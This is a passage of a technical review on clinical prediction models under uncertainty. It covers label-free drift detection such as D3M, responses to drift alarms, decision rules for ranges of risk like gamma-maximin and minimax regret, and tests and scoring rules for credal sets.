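Outcomes may take months to arrive, so Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement among plausible models instead. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developer trains a neural network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives a distribution over predictions for each patient. The average prediction is the one that doctors receive.
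2. **Calibrate.** The software draws a group of held-out patients from the original population and samples 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for them. It finds the alternative that differs from the main model's predicted classes for the largest share of patients, and records that share. It repeats this for 1,000 groups.
3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the same maximum for a group of new patients. It raises an alarm if the result is above, for example, the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

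The hospital does not need the original training data for the last step, which helps when privacy rules prevent the developer from sharing it.

The guarantee applies to an idealized version that searches every model in a set $H$, which contains the models whose error in the original population is below a limit. Let $f$ be the deployed model, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the original and new populations. The ideal version compares

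$$d_0=\max_{h\in H}P_0\big(h(x)\ne f(x)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad d_1=\max_{h\in H}P_1\big(h(x)\ne f(x)\big).$$

Nguyen and colleagues count a shift as harmful if some model in $H$ disagrees with $f$ more often in the new population than in the old one. For other shifts, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training data grow. With enough patients, the method detects a harmful shift with high probability if $d_1$ exceeds $d_0$. All of this assumes a yes-or-no outcome and no concept shift.

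Some harmful shifts go undetected no matter how many patients the hospital checks. Suppose one plausible alternative disagrees with the deployed model on 3% of old patients and 5% of new ones, and another disagrees on 6% of old patients and 4% of new ones. The maximum disagreement falls from 6% to 5%, which does not trigger an alarm. But if the first alternative is always right, the deployed model's error rate has risen from 3% to 5%.

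The practical version also measures something slightly different because it draws each alternative class at random from the sampled probabilities. Patients with a risk near 50% therefore produce disagreement even if every plausible model gives them the same risk. As a result, the maximum disagreement mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which a credal set would separate.

### How D3M performed

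Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that predicted death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They first trained the model on patients from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year up to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the change.

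D3M's advantage was therefore that it didn't raise alarms when the model still worked. The age test was also easy. About 0.8% of the youngest group died, compared with 7.8% of the oldest, so even a model that predicted survival for everyone would have had an error rate almost ten times as high in the oldest group.

Small groups of patients gave less reliable results. The table shows how often three methods detected a known loss of performance at other hospitals:

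| Data and method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart disease: Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Heart disease: classifier test | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Lymph node images: D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Lymph node images: Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Lymph node images: classifier test | 11% | 59% | 59% |

Detectron, an older disagreement method, needs the training data and further training at each check. The classifier test looks for any change in the inputs, harmful or not. D3M's detection rate reached 99% with 200 heart patients.

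These rates are probably optimistic for D3M. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar patients, and counted only those runs. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the known deterioration, which a hospital cannot do if it has not yet had a harmful shift.

### A new test kit and a sepsis alert

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. Noori and colleagues report that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a change in patients' latest values of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release. Staff traced the change to a new LDH test kit Clalit had introduced centrally in March. The distribution shifted gradually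 because a patient's latest value changed only when they were tested again.

To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model on later records with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. The effect was small because LDH had little influence on the model's predictions. The same change in a more influential input could have had a much larger effect. Noori and colleagues suggest that even small changes of this kind can lead to clinically meaningful errors, but the simulation doesn't show that any patient would have received different care.

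In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the alert was producing too many false warnings. Fever, which had often pointed to bacterial sepsis, was now often a sign of the virus, so the same recorded signs carried a different risk than before. Elsewhere, Rezk and colleagues (2024) followed models for events such as delirium and sepsis and found no notable surge in alerts during that period.

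### Why a drift alarm does not measure harm

The LDH alarm was correct, but the change behind it had almost no effect on predictions. It is more dangerous to miss a change that makes predictions wrong, which can happen when concept shift leaves every input unchanged. Suppose a hospital starts giving preventive blood thinners to all its patients without recording this in the model's inputs, and the risk of a clot falls from 20% to 10%. The inputs, the model's predictions and D3M's disagreement rates all stay the same, so a test on inputs has nothing to detect and D3M raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate. Without outcomes, no monitor that uses these records can detect that the predictions are now twice as high as they should be.

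Even with outcome data, a hospital that tracks only the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, can miss changes in calibration. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their calibration got worse. Rezk and colleagues also found stable AUCs alongside changes in calibration at two hospitals.

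Averages can also hide errors in small groups. In New York, Noori and colleagues monitored a model that predicts missed appointments. It predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening visits, but they missed 58.5%. These visits made up only 0.07% of all predictions, so the error hardly affected the overall result.

### Responding to an alarm

A reasonable response is to look for the cause, limit the use of the predictions in the meantime, collect local outcomes, and then correct the model. Some of these steps have more evidence behind them than others:

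| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Find the cause | Used at Clalit, where staff traced the change to the test kit |
| Widen the credal set | A reasoned proposal |
| Withhold predictions | Used in Bern for one kind of alert, with no reported effect on patients' outcomes |
| Collect outcomes in the affected groups | Proposed by Dolin and colleagues |
| Recalibrate | Tested on medical images, where it restored coverage and improved calibration |
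| Retrain | Common, but can make the model worse for some patients |

The right correction depends on what caused the drift. If a new kit gives different LDH values, converting them to the old scale solves the problem, and a wider range of risks would only hide it. The model may also cause drift. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a risk of 20%, doctors treat them because of the prediction, and only 100 have the event instead of 200. The model seems to overestimate risk, but lowering its predictions could lead doctors to withhold a treatment that works. Staff should therefore check whether treatment has changed before they recalibrate.

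If the cause is still unknown, the hospital can widen the credal set to include rates consistent with the new outcomes. In the betting example, 23 embolisms in 50 patients give a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 60%, so the range could temporarily become 15% to 60%. An alarm based on inputs alone doesn't show which way or how far to widen the range. If the wider range would also be a guess, withholding the prediction is safer. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the unit stopped sending alerts during that hour.

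Dolin and colleagues suggest identifying the affected subgroups and collecting outcomes there first. This saves work, but the hospital should also check a random sample of other patients, because a concept shift may affect groups whose inputs look normal. If the model still ranks patients well, recalibration may be enough. Retraining can improve the ranking, but Guan and colleagues warn that a model trained on new data may lose accuracy on rare conditions it used to detect. Staff should therefore test the new version on older cases too. They also need to set new reference values for the monitor, or it will keep comparing patients with the old population.

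### What regulators expect

According to Dolin and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines on software as a medical device emphasise continued evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. They add that monitoring after deployment is central to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks. Noori and colleagues describe more recent FDA guidance, including drafts from 2025, that emphasises managing a model throughout its life cycle.

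Practice falls well short of these expectations. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A hospital that buys a model should therefore ask the vendor for such a plan, and be ready to collect outcomes and set alarm thresholds itself.

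## Choosing an action from a range of probabilities

A doctor who has a range of risks for a patient still has to decide what to do. When the risk is a single number, the usual method is a treatment threshold, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out in 1975. Suppose a missed disease does 4 units of harm to the patient, an unnecessary treatment does 1, and the other outcomes do none. At a risk $p$, the expected harm is $1-p$ with treatment and $4p$ without it. Treatment is better when $4p>1-p$, or when the risk is above 20%.

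A doctor can therefore often decide without an exact risk. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, points out that a choice between two treatments only requires knowing whether the risk is above or below the threshold. A range of 2% to 30% does not settle the choice here, because the threshold falls within it.

### Rules for a range that straddles the threshold

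Two well-known rules give opposite answers for this range. Gamma-maximin picks the action with the best worst case, that is, the lowest worst expected loss. Minimax regret picks the action with the smallest worst regret, where regret is how much more an action loses than the best action would have lost at the same risk. If $L(a,p)$ is the expected loss of action $a$ under distribution $p$, the rules are

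$$\min_a\max_{p\in Q}L(a,p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_a\max_{p\in Q}\Big[L(a,p)-\min_b L(b,p)\Big].$$

| | Loss at 2% | Loss at 30% | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Do not treat | 0.08 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

Gamma-maximin selects treatment because its worst-case expected loss is 0.98, compared with 1.20 for no treatment. Minimax regret selects no treatment. At a risk of 2%, treating the patient loses 0.90 more than necessary (0.98 − 0.08), while at a risk of 30%, not treating loses only 0.50 more (1.20 − 0.70). Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give a shortcut for applying minimax regret to two actions, which is to treat if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. The midpoint here is 16%, which is below the threshold.

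The choice under gamma-maximin can depend on harms that the decision doesn't affect. Suppose the probability of disease ranges from 2% to 22%. The worst losses are 0.98 with treatment and 0.88 without, so gamma-maximin favors no treatment. If every patient with the disease suffers an extra harm of 1, treated or not, the threshold is still 20%, but the worst losses become 1.00 with treatment and 1.10 without, so gamma-maximin favors treatment. Regret doesn't change, because the extra harm adds equally to the losses of both options. For a single choice between two treatments, this is a good reason to prefer minimax regret.

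Other rules may leave several actions open. E-admissibility keeps every action that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. Maximality, the rule behind the non-dominated diagnoses, drops an action only if some other action is better under every distribution. Troffaes (2018) notes in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that the two rules always agree when there are only two actions. Here both keep treatment and non-treatment, so the doctor still has to choose between them.

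| Rule | What it needs | Does it name one action? |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | The worst expected loss of each action | Yes, except for ties |
| Minimax regret | The loss of each action compared with the best one at every risk | Yes, except for ties |
| E-admissibility | A search for a distribution that makes each action best | Often not |
| Maximality | A comparison of every pair of actions across the set | Often not |

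Troffaes compares several rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Gamma-maximin selects one bet, E-admissibility keeps three and maximality keeps four. As the credal set shrinks, E-admissibility and maximality keep the same options or fewer. Gamma-maximin usually selects one action even in complete ignorance, so a definite recommendation from it doesn't indicate good evidence.

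All these rules treat a risk as either possible or impossible, so the ends of the range strongly influence the decision. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each possible risk a weight between 0 and 1, called its degree of membership, and multiplying the regret at that risk by the weight. The weights need not add up to one. If a doctor gives half weight to risks below 12%, because only one old study reported them, the worst weighted regret of treatment falls from 0.90 to 0.45. That is below the 0.50 for non-treatment, so the doctor treats. Choosing the weights requires judgement, as does setting a sharp boundary at 2%.

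Caution can count against treatment. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, use a model that puts weights on the possible probabilities and gives bad ones extra influence. Caution in this model favours treatment when the diagnosis is in doubt, but counts against it when the treatment's success is in doubt. Gamma-maximin can behave similarly. Suppose a patient certainly has the disease, which causes a loss of 4 if untreated, and treatment either cures it or causes a complication with a loss of 10. If the chance of a complication is between 10% and 50%, the worst expected loss from treatment is 5, which exceeds the loss of 4 without it, so under gamma-maximin the patient is not treated.

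### Adding a further test

Often the doctor can also order a test. Suppose it detects 90% of cases, correctly clears 90% of healthy patients and costs 0.1, and the doctor treats only if it is positive. Its expected loss is

$$0.1+4p\times0.1+(1-p)\times0.1=0.2+0.3p.$$

| | Loss at 2% | Loss at 30% | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Do not treat | 0.08 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.91 |
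| Test first | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Gamma-maximin and minimax regret now both select testing. E-admissibility and maximality rule out immediate treatment, because testing is better at every probability in the range, but they still allow the doctor to do nothing. Comparing the ranges of loss alone is enough to rule out treatment here, since its lowest loss (0.70) is above the highest loss from testing (0.29). *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) lists this simpler comparison as interval dominance.

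The worst-case regret of not treating has risen from 0.50 to 0.91, although that option itself has not changed. Regret depends on the alternatives, so the software has to recalculate it when a test becomes available or a scanner breaks down.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes the equivalent thresholds for a single risk. In this example, testing is best when the risk is between 2.7% and 69%, if the test's cost is ignored. Including the cost of 0.1 narrows that range to 5.4% to 62%.

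The rules again lead to different choices when the test is expensive. Under minimax regret, a doctor would test at a cost of up to 0.49, the same limit as for a doctor who used the midpoint risk of 16%. Under gamma-maximin, the limit is 0.79, so the doctor would still test at a cost of 0.70. Maximality also allows the test at that cost, since neither alternative is better at every risk. E-admissibility excludes it, because testing is not the best choice at any single risk between 2% and 30%. Treating four out of five such patients at random would lose 0.80 per patient whatever the risk, while testing at a cost of 0.70 would lose between 0.81 and 0.89. Few doctors would treat at random, but the comparison shows that this cost is too high.

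### Guarding against rare, severe losses

Gamma-maximin allows for doubt about the probabilities but still averages over outcomes. If the risk is known to be exactly 10%, the expected loss is 0.90 with treatment and 0.40 without, so the rule selects no treatment. One patient in ten then suffers the loss of 4. A hospital may want to avoid such losses even if the average outcome is somewhat worse.

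*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* proposes a rule that guards against both dangers. It counts only the part of each loss above a limit $v$, and then applies Gamma-maximin to that excess:

$$\min_a\max_{q\in Q}E_q\big[\max(\text{loss}(a,Y)-v,\,0)\big].$$

With $v=1$, an unnecessary treatment no longer counts, and a missed disease counts as 3. At a known risk of 10%, the expected excess is 0 with treatment and 0.30 without, so the rule selects treatment.

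The user sets $\tau$, the share of worst losses to guard against. The software then tries many values of $v$ on patients with known outcomes and keeps the one that gives the lowest conditional value at risk, the average of the worst share $\tau$ of losses. A second setting, $\alpha$, determines the size of the credal set. With $\tau=1$, the rule becomes Gamma-maximin. With $\alpha=1$, the credal set shrinks to one distribution, and the rule guards only against severe outcomes. If both equal 1, the rule minimises the ordinary expected loss.

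The rule can also choose a single distribution to report, but the probabilities in that distribution are not calibrated. In one of the paper's examples, the true probabilities of two classes are 80% and 20%, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and $v$ is 0.5. The best report is 61% and 39%. The best report would be the same if the true probabilities were 95% and 5%. A doctor who compared the reported 39% with a 20% treatment threshold would then treat a patient whose risk was 5%.

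The researchers tested this version on PathMNIST, a collection of small microscope images of tissue. They combined the rule with CreWare, whose credal sets widen when few training images resemble the new one. They compared this combination with the credal wrapper using the same decision rule, and with two methods that train a single network to limit its worst losses. The test images came from different patients than the training images, and the researchers also added artificial damage at five levels of severity.

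CreWare with the rule had a conditional value at risk no higher than the alternatives' at every level of damage, whether the measure averaged the worst 1%, 5% or 20% of losses. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs when the damage was mild and lower when it was severe. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. The advantage was smaller with the Brier score, which, unlike the logarithmic loss, limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

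A low conditional value at risk can also be misleading. With the largest possible credal set, the method gave every tissue type the same probability. This did well on the worst losses, but its average loss was much higher, and such a prediction is useless to a pathologist. Anyone evaluating the rule therefore has to look at both conditional value at risk and average loss.

The paper also tested decisions on simulated patients who were healthy or had flu or sepsis. Sending a septic patient home carried a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one to intensive care carried a loss of 8. The training data contained very few septic patients with one unusual set of signs.

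| | Conditional value at risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One network, lowest expected cost | 10.2 | 1.63 |
| CreWare with the rule | 6.7 | 1.97 |

The average cost rose by about a fifth, but far fewer septic patients were sent home. With a single network's probabilities or the credal wrapper's sets, the same rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care, and the average cost was roughly three times as high. The rule therefore works well only when the credal sets are wide for the right patients. The researchers designed the simulation around a group with too little training data, which favours a method that looks for similar training examples. When they increased the number of septic patients from this group in the training data from six to 30, CreWare lost most of its advantage.

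### Referring uncertain cases to a clinician

If several actions remain, the software can pass the decision to a specialist. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* does not include this option, but it is a natural use of E-admissibility or maximality. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* points out that a credal set can leave actions incomparable, so the decision maker has to supply a rule for choosing between them. After a referral, the specialist still has to make that choice.

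The specialists' workload depends on how many ranges straddle the threshold. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 900 of whom resemble many patients in the training data. If the range straddles the threshold for 10% of these 900 and 60% of the other 100, the specialists receive 150 referrals, which take 50 hours at 20 minutes each. The unusual patients make up 10% of all patients but 40% of the referrals, so they would bear much of any delay. Patients whose range is narrow but wrong would not be referred.

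Specialists can be wrong too. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) compares clinical judgement with guidelines by multiplying the chance of a wrong choice by the loss it causes. Suppose a patient would go untreated under minimax regret, and specialists choose wrongly for one in five such patients. If the true risk is 30%, referral reduces the average regret from 0.50 to 0.10. If the true risk is 2%, not treating was already the right choice, and referral raises the average regret from 0 to 0.18. These figures don't include the specialist's time.

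The hospital can therefore refer the patients with the most at stake first. For a range of 18% to 22%, the worst regret is only 0.10 whichever action the doctor takes, so a specialist who can only narrow that range is hardly worth consulting. Referral to a specialist who can tell whether the patient has the disease is more like a test, and the hospital should compare it with the other actions as it would a test.

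### What is known about how clinicians decide

Doctors seem to use thresholds, but not always the ones a calculation would give. *How do physicians decide to treat* found that their choices were consistent with a threshold, and that a model combining intuition with deliberate reasoning fitted those choices better than expected utility or simple regret did.

According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculated treatment thresholds for tuberculosis are around 2% to 3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by a missed case. Thresholds also depend on how ill the patient is. In a study of hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, the threshold was about 80% for stable hospital patients and 3.4% for unstable ones.

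If the probability ranges from 2% to 30%, a doctor with a treatment threshold of 50% would not treat, because the whole range lies below it. At a threshold of 3%, Gamma-maximin and minimax regret both lead to treatment if the losses assigned to unnecessary and missed treatment match that threshold. A hospital that has not agreed on its thresholds may gain more from discussing them than from narrowing the range.

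Lists of diagnoses raise a different problem because they can include unlikely ones. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal prediction sets for abnormal cervical cells with the sets of labels several experts gave the same images. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones. These extra entries could lead a doctor to order unnecessary tests, or to get used to ignoring entries and miss a correct one.

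*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of advanced lung cancer, recommends closer monitoring or further biomarker tests when a prediction set is ambiguous, and advises against changing treatment because of the ambiguity alone. This is sensible when waiting is safe, but it is the developers' advice rather than a finding about what doctors do. These studies did not test whether doctors make better decisions with a range or a set than with a single probability.

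### Do cautious rules give up too much?

Gamma-maximin can lead to much unnecessary treatment. If 1,000 patients each have a risk range of 2% to 30% and the true risk is 2%, it leads to treating them all, 980 of them unnecessarily, for a total loss of 980. Leaving them all untreated would have lost 80. Manski calls the maximin approach "intentionally ultra-conservative" and recommends minimax regret, which in this example gives a total loss at most 500 higher than the best action would. He also accepts that averaging over the possible risks is well motivated when the weights have a credible basis.

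Elga's objection, that Gamma-maximin can make a person pay to avoid relevant information, applies when a test causes dilation. Suppose a free test of unknown reliability turns a risk of exactly 50% into a range of 0 to 100%, whatever the result. The doctor can treat, do nothing or observe the patient in hospital, which always costs 0.6:

| | Worst loss before the test | Worst loss after either result |
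|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Observe | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Do nothing | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Without the test, Gamma-maximin recommends treatment, with an expected loss of 0.50. After either result, it recommends observation, with a loss of 0.60. A doctor who foresees this would accept up to 0.10 in extra expected loss to avoid seeing the result. Minimax regret leads to the same switch. Troffaes notes that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against Gamma-maximin in sequences of decisions and compared it with E-admissibility. After the test, however, E-admissibility permits all three options, so the doctor may still choose treatment but doesn't have to.

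One reply is to choose the whole plan before the test. The plan "treat whatever the result" has an expected loss of 0.50, so the free test does no harm. The plan "treat only after a positive result" has an expected loss of $2.5(1-t)$, where $t$ is the chance that the test is right, so it is better once the doctor knows that $t$ is above 80%. Dominitz and Manski consider such advance planning appropriate for algorithms, because their designers have to fix the rule before any patient's data arrive. They add that it is controversial when nobody has to commit. Bayesians object that results that did not occur should not influence the decision. In the example, the doctor would also have to stick to treatment after the test, even though the same cautious rule would then favour observation.

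Sevim and Felder report that some researchers regard the dislike of unknown probabilities as a bias that leads people to avoid information, while others think it right to be careful when the true probabilities are obscure. Their own analysis shows that demand for tests falls if people dislike the uncertainty about what the test will show, but may rise or fall if they dislike not knowing the correct probability. They also cite evidence that people avoid tests much less when an effective treatment is available. A patient may have good reasons not to want a result, but those reasons don't apply to a hospital's software, so its designers should check that the rule never makes a free test look harmful.

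## Testing whether the sets are valid and useful

Minimax regret and similar rules protect a patient only if the true risk lies inside the range. A range of 0 to 100% always contains the true risk but never helps a doctor choose. A narrower range is more useful but more likely to miss the true risk. Any test of a credal method therefore has to measure both the width of the sets and their validity, meaning whether they contain the true risk.

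### What a valid set contains

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, call a model valid if its credal set $Q(x)$ contains the true distribution of outcomes for every record $x$:

$$p(\cdot\mid x)\in Q(x)\quad\text{for all }x.$$

Javanmardi and colleagues require this only with high probability.

Nobody can check the condition for a single patient, because the patient either has an embolism or doesn't, and both outcomes are compatible with a range of 15% to 28%. The true risk also depends on what the record contains. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same gene mutation, and other doctors could have compared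 her with a different group and reached a different number.

Groups are easier to check. If patient $i$ has the range from $\underline p_i$ to $\overline p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ is 0 or 1, Höltgen calls the ranges imprecisely calibrated when

$$\sum_i\underline p_i\ \le\ \sum_i y_i\ \le\ \sum_i\overline p_i.$$

If 100 patients each have a predicted embolism risk of 15% to 28%, about 15 to 28 of them should have embolisms. With only 100 patients, the count can easily fall outside this range by chance. If the true risk were 28%, for example, there would be more than 28 cases almost half the time. Fewer than 9 or more than 36 cases would be hard to attribute to chance. Höltgen points out that ranges of 0 to 100% always pass this test.

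Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose 1,000 patients all have the range 15% to 28%, but the true risk is 5% for the younger half and 35% for the older half. The hospital expects 150 to 280 events and sees about 200, so the ranges pass the check. But among the 500 younger patients, it expects at least 75 events and sees about 25. Based on Höltgen's argument, the hospital could check groups in which the outcome matters equally. If the ranges hold in each group, they also give correct bounds on the total harm or benefit.

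When several experts label each case, their votes can be used to check individual prediction sets, although the votes measure opinion. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues checked how often credal sets contained the experts' shares of votes. Methods with higher coverage had larger sets. For conformal prediction sets, good average coverage can hide poor coverage of the votes in individual cases. On mouse bone images, four conformal methods had an average coverage of about 90%, but only 74% to 79% of the individual sets contained labels that together received at least 90% of the votes.

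Another approach is to calibrate the predictions derived from a set without knowing whether the set is valid. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses held-out cases to calibrate lists of classes derived from the convex hull of an ensemble. This brought the lists closer to their target for individual cases, even when each calibration case had only one label.

### A statistical test of calibration

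If the set is valid, it must contain at least one calibrated prediction rule, namely the true risks. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) turned this into a test for ensembles by looking for a weighted average of the networks that is calibrated. It used the same weights for every case. Jürgens and colleagues let the weights depend on the case, since one network may be better for young patients and another for old ones. Their test works as follows:

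1. A small neural network learns how to weight the ensemble's predictions for each case. It uses separate data and tries to make the combined prediction both accurate and calibrated.
2. The software combines the predictions for the test cases and measures their calibration error.
3. It draws cases at random and gives them artificial outcomes according to the combined predictions. The predictions are calibrated for these outcomes by construction, so any remaining error is due to chance.
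4. It repeats the third step, for example 100 times, and rejects the set if the real error is above the 95th percentile of the artificial ones.

In simulations with 400 test cases, the new test's rate of false rejections was much closer to the chosen level than that of the older test, which rejected too rarely. With two classes, the new test's rate sometimes slightly exceeded that level. With three of the four measures of calibration error, the new test detected nearly all the invalid sets, even when the truth lay just outside them.

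On real photographs, Jürgens and colleagues tested ordinary ensembles and networks that randomly switch off some of their units. The results again differed considerably between measures, and the measure most similar to the networks' training objective led to the fewest rejections. A hospital should therefore choose the measure before it sees the results.

Passing the test is weak evidence of validity. In the example with younger and older patients, predicting 20% for everyone is calibrated and lies inside every patient's range. The test would accept the set, although it contains neither group's true risk. More generally, a set can pass whenever every patient's range includes the overall event rate. Rejection is more informative because it shows that the set is invalid for at least some patients. It doesn't show how far to widen the ranges, a question Jürgens and colleagues leave for later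 work.

### Why ordinary scores do not carry over

Researchers usually judge exact probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score if they report what they believe. The Brier score is an example. If the true risk is $p$ and the report is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. A forecaster who believes only that the risk is between 15% and 28% has no single $p$ to put into the formula. Simple ways around this all have a flaw:

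| Which value to score | Penalty if embolism | Penalty if no embolism | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end closer to the outcome | 0.52 | 0.02 | A range of 0–100% never gets a penalty |
| The end farther from the outcome | 0.72 | 0.08 | Reporting exactly 21.5% is better in both cases |
| The midpoint | 0.62 | 0.05 | A range of 0–43% gets the same score |

*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) converts a medical expert system's imprecise probabilities into exact ones and applies the Brier score. According to the paper, predictions for a disease may score badly simply because its signs are not clear-cut. Even predictions that match the true risk exactly have an expected penalty of 0.25 when the risk is 50%, compared with about 0.05 when it is 5%, so models should be compared on the same patients.

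Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version. The following conditions can't all be true:

- Some reasonable beliefs are ranges rather than exact probabilities.
- The penalty is a single real number.
- It depends only on the report and on what happens.
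- A small change in the report changes the penalty only slightly.
- No reasonable report is dominated, which would mean that another report is never worse and sometimes better.
- Forecasters strictly prefer to report their own range.

The reason is easiest to see for one event, where a range consists of two numbers. No continuous function can turn every such pair into a different single number, so a continuous penalty must be the same for at least two different ranges if the event happens. Their penalties must also be equal if it doesn't happen, because otherwise one range would dominate the other. A forecaster who believes one of these ranges then has no reason to report it instead of the other.

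### What truthful elicitation changes

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* confirms the impossibility in a stark form. If forecasters prefer one report to another only when it does at least as well under every distribution they consider possible, the only proper scores are those that give every report the same score. The paper then avoids the problem by involving the person who will use the forecast:

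1. The decision maker announces a probability distribution over possible ways of weighting the set's extreme points, but not which weighting they will use.
2. The forecaster reports a credal set.
3. The decision maker draws a weighting at random, uses it to average the set into one distribution, and takes the best action under that distribution.
4. The forecaster receives a share of the resulting benefit and perhaps a fixed fee.

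Suppose forecasters are paid according to the Brier score, and the weight on the upper end of their reported range is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If they judge each draw by applying the same weight to their own beliefs, reporting their honest range gives a lower expected penalty than any other report. For someone who believes the probability is between 15% and 28%, reporting exactly 21.5% raises the expected penalty by 0.0014, and reporting 0 to 100% raises it by 0.14.

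The impossibility theorem still applies to scores without a random element. If a single weighting is fixed and announced, a forecaster could report the weighted average and lose nothing. The new method also requires decisions that change with small differences in probability. A doctor who treats only when the probability is above 20% would act the same way at 15% and at 18%, so the payment could not distinguish them.

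Honest reporting is also a different problem from choosing between models. If a hospital applied this score to its records, a range with midpoint $m$ and width $w$ would have an average excess penalty of

$$(m-r)^2+\frac{w^2}{12},$$

where $r$ is the actual event rate. The midpoint alone would always score better than the range, so the hospital would still end up favouring false precision.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a credal set by the decisions it leads to. They assume that the user follows Gamma-maximin and record the resulting loss. The overall score is the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, such as one for each hospital. They show that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, so a hospital has to report losses and calibration separately.

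### Accuracy of lists of diagnoses

Discounted accuracy scores a list of $k$ possible diagnoses as $1/k$ if it contains the correct one and zero if it doesn't. Suppose a model that gives single answers is right for 80 of 100 patients. A credal version keeps the single answer for 70 patients and is right for 63 of them. For the other 30, it gives a pair of diagnoses, and 27 of these pairs contain the correct one.

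| | Always one diagnosis | Credal version | Always all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis included | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Average length | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Discounted accuracy | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Correct pair worth 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Correct pair worth 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Discounted accuracy gives a pair of diagnoses the same credit, on average, as picking one of the two at random. Two common variants, u65 and u80, reward caution by raising the score for a correct pair from 0.50 to 0.65 and 0.80, respectively. For a correct set of $k$ diagnoses, with $x=1/k$, the u65 score is $1.6x-0.6x^2$ and the u80 score is $2.2x-1.2x^2$.

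The credal version is better than the single answers only if a correct pair is worth more than 0.63. A pair's worth depends on what a doctor does with it. If a quick test can distinguish the two diagnoses, 0.80 may be too low, but if both need urgent and incompatible treatments, even 0.50 may be too high. None of these scores reflects that missing an embolism is worse than missing a mild pneumonia.

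### Accuracy as uncertain cases are removed

An accuracy-rejection curve, like the one for the Camelyon17 slides, shows how the accuracy of single answers changes as the software removes the most uncertain cases. In the example with 100 patients, removing the 30 with pairs raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, while removing 30 at random would leave it at about 80%. But if removing the 30 patients for whom an ordinary model is least confident also gives 90%, the credal set has added nothing to this task.

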